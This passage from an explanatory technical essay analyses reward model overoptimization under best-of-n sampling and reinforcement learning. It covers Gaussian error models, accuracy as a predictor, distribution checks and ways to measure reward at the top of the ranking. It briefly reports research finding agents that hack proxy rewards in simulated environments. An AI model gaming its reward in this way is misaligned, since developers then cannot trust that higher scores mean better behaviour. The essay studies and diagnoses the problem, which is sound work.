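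They also remark that on easier problems most answers contain the right number, but some do not give it in the required format. If the grading counts such answers as wrong, then the reward model systematically overrates badly formatted answers. That would be a mixture, like the glitch in the earlier example, and part of the measured fall would reflect worse formatting rather than worse mathematical ability. One could check this by discarding badly formatted answers before running best-of-n. If the downturn disappeared, formatting would explain it without any theory of error variance.

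The BigBench-Hard results suggest that the error also depends on the true reward. A random answer on that benchmark is probably right more than 1.7% of the time. If so, selection made the answers worse on net, which could not happen if the error were independent of the true reward.

In an appendix, Yu and colleagues plot score against typicality for all the answers to a problem and color each point by whether the answer is correct. A pure variance account predicts that the reward model underrates unusual answers about as often as it overrates them, while a mixture account predicts mostly overrating. The share of correct answers in each region of the plots would help distinguish the two accounts, but the paper uses the plots to illustrate individual answers and does not report those shares.

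### Predicting losses from accuracy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of answers. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tests whether accuracy predicts what happens under optimization, and compares the results to those of the Gaussian model with independent noise.

The researchers trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

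In the Gaussian model, this ratio is ρ for best-of-n, whatever the value of n. The earlier formula for accuracy, 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, then gives

ρ = sin(π(accuracy − 1/2)).

The study's own prediction concerns σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²), the slope s of the regression line when the noise is independent. The paper calls the equation too complex to solve analytically and plots a numerical solution, but it has a simple analytic solution. This slope equals ρ², so the solution is the square of the expression for ρ above.

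| Accuracy | Share of the possible gain, ρ | Slope, ρ² |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The study describes the slope as a degree of overoptimization, but in this model the slope only determines the shortfall. The true reward never falls when accuracy is above 50%.

The predictions held only roughly. Accuracy and the share of the gain had a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but proxies with similar accuracy often gave different results, and some pairs were far from the predicted curve. Stronger selection hardly ever lowered the gold reward when the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, but when 15% of that model's training labels were flipped, stronger selection eventually lowered the gold reward for nearly all proxies, even at similar accuracy. The researchers conclude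 that regressional noise dominates in the first case and that more complex effects are present in the second.

The second case is incompatible with joint Gaussianity, possibly because the gold model trained on flipped labels is itself erratic on unusual answers. If so, some of the measured fall comes from errors in the gold model, and a person might not consider the selected answers worse at all. The same doubt applies to some degree to every experiment that uses a gold model, although it is smaller if the gold model is much better than the proxies.

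The study also shows that the choice of answers used to test a reward model matters. Accuracy was the best predictor for reinforcement learning when the better answer in each pair came from near the top of the gold ranking and the worse one from the middle, and for best-of-n when the better answer came from the middle and the worse one from lower down. The researchers think this is because reinforcement learning optimized more aggressively, which makes agreement about the best answers more important.

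Calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies, barely predicted the outcome. Its rank correlation with the outcome was 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning. Calibration error is averaged over the whole test set, where the answers that strong selection would pick are rare.

### Why correlations, histograms and tails are not enough

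A high correlation between proxy and true reward does not rule out overoptimization. The correlation is between 0.82 and 0.94 in several of the constructed examples where overoptimization occurs, but only 0.6 in the jointly Gaussian example, where it never occurs.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents in several simulated environments and found reward hacking even where the proxy correlated positively with the true reward. In some environments, the agent's behavior changed abruptly as it became more capable, so the correlation measured before the change was a poor predictor of results afterward.

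Plots of each reward's distribution are more informative, although they can rule out the jointly Gaussian model but not confirm it. Jointly Gaussian rewards must each be Gaussian on their own, so one non-Gaussian reward is enough to reject the model. Aouad and colleagues checked the gold reward on four test prompts using normal Q–Q plots, which compare the sorted scores with the values expected from a Gaussian sample of the same size. Gaussian scores would lie on a straight line, and these did not. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. With 8,192 answers per prompt, the typical sampling error in the skewness of Gaussian scores would be only about 0.03, so even the mildest case is clearly not Gaussian.

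The rewards for those four prompts are therefore not jointly Gaussian, but this may not cause overoptimization. Stretching the scale of a Gaussian true reward unevenly can make it arbitrarily skewed, and the expected true reward still never falls as optimization of the proxy increases.

Even a perfectly straight Q–Q plot would not show that the proxy and true rewards are jointly Gaussian. The true reward is exactly Gaussian in the glitch example, the proxy reward is in the length example, and both are in the example where the proxy has the wrong sign beyond ±3. Joint Gaussianity also requires every weighted sum of the two rewards to be Gaussian. In the wrong-sign example, the difference between the rewards is not Gaussian, because it is zero for 99.7% of answers and at least 6 points in size for the rest.

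Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimization method to measure how quickly extreme reward model scores become rare, and found the tails consistent with light-tailed error. The scores are evidence about the error if the error X is independent of the true reward V. In that case, the score U = V + X satisfies E[exp(bU)] = E[exp(bV)] E[exp(bX)], so a light-tailed score implies a light-tailed error.

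This finding makes heavy-tailed independent error a less likely explanation for the observed downturns. The other explanations remain possible, since the glitch and the two error variances both cause overoptimization under best-of-n without heavy tails.

### Measuring the regression curve at the top

Whether overoptimization occurs depends on the regression curve g(u) at the scores that selection reaches. A developer can estimate this curve by drawing many answers per prompt, ranking them by score within each prompt, and checking the true reward of answers from the top 10%, the top 1% and the top 0.1%. Best-of-100 takes 63% of its winners from the top 1%, and best-of-1,000 takes the same share from the top 0.1%. The developer therefore needs true-reward labels for very highly ranked answers, but not many for ordinary ones.

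Aouad and colleagues already have suitable data, a test set of more than a million answers with both proxy and gold scores. The eight answers with the highest proxy scores for each of the 128 prompts make up the top 0.1%, 1,024 in total. Comparing their average gold score with that of the next 74 answers per prompt, the rest of the top 1%, would show whether g falls near the top. Answers to the same prompt are not independent, so the precision would depend mainly on the number of prompts.

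Curves of the average reward against n are a poor substitute. Gao and colleagues plot the mean gold reward against the mean proxy reward at each strength of selection, so each point averages over winners with many different scores. An earlier example showed that g can dip without the best-of-n average falling.

A falling g would confirm overoptimization but not explain it. The lowest-scoring answers can help explain it, even though best-of-n never selects them when n is large. The table gives the mean true reward at a very high and a very low score in the earlier examples.

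| Example | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly Gaussian, correlation 0.6 | 1.80 at +5 | −1.80 at −5 |
| Larger errors on unusual answers | 0.31 at +5 | −0.31 at −5 |
| Larger errors on bad answers | −0.59 at +5 | −0.97 at −5 |
| Reward for length | 0.75 at +3 | −5.25 at −3 |
| Glitch that adds 20 points | 0 at +20 | −3 at −3 |

If errors are large on unusual answers of ordinary quality, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers are both close to average in quality, because extreme scores are mostly error. If errors are larger on bad answers, both groups are bad. A glitch that only adds points doesn't push good answers to the bottom, so the lowest scores still go to the worst answers. Real reward models may combine several of these flaws, but a developer who found excellent answers among the lowest scores would have good reason to suspect erratic scoring rather than a glitch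 that only adds points.

The next step is to split the high-scoring answers by type, such as length, format or topic, and by how unusual they are. If g falls overall but rises within each type, the fall comes from a change in the mix of answers, and correcting the score of the overrated type would remove it. If instead the curve gets flatter as answers become more unusual, it is better to shrink the scores of unusual answers toward their average. If g falls even among typical answers of a single type, the reward model is wrong about something that neither split captures, and a penalty on unusual answers would not help.

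*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* compares the score distributions of right and wrong answers. When the true reward is correctness, the ratio of these distributions at a given score determines g. Yu and colleagues plot correctness against both score and typicality, but only for single problems. Combining the two approaches over many problems would test the competing explanations on the same answers.
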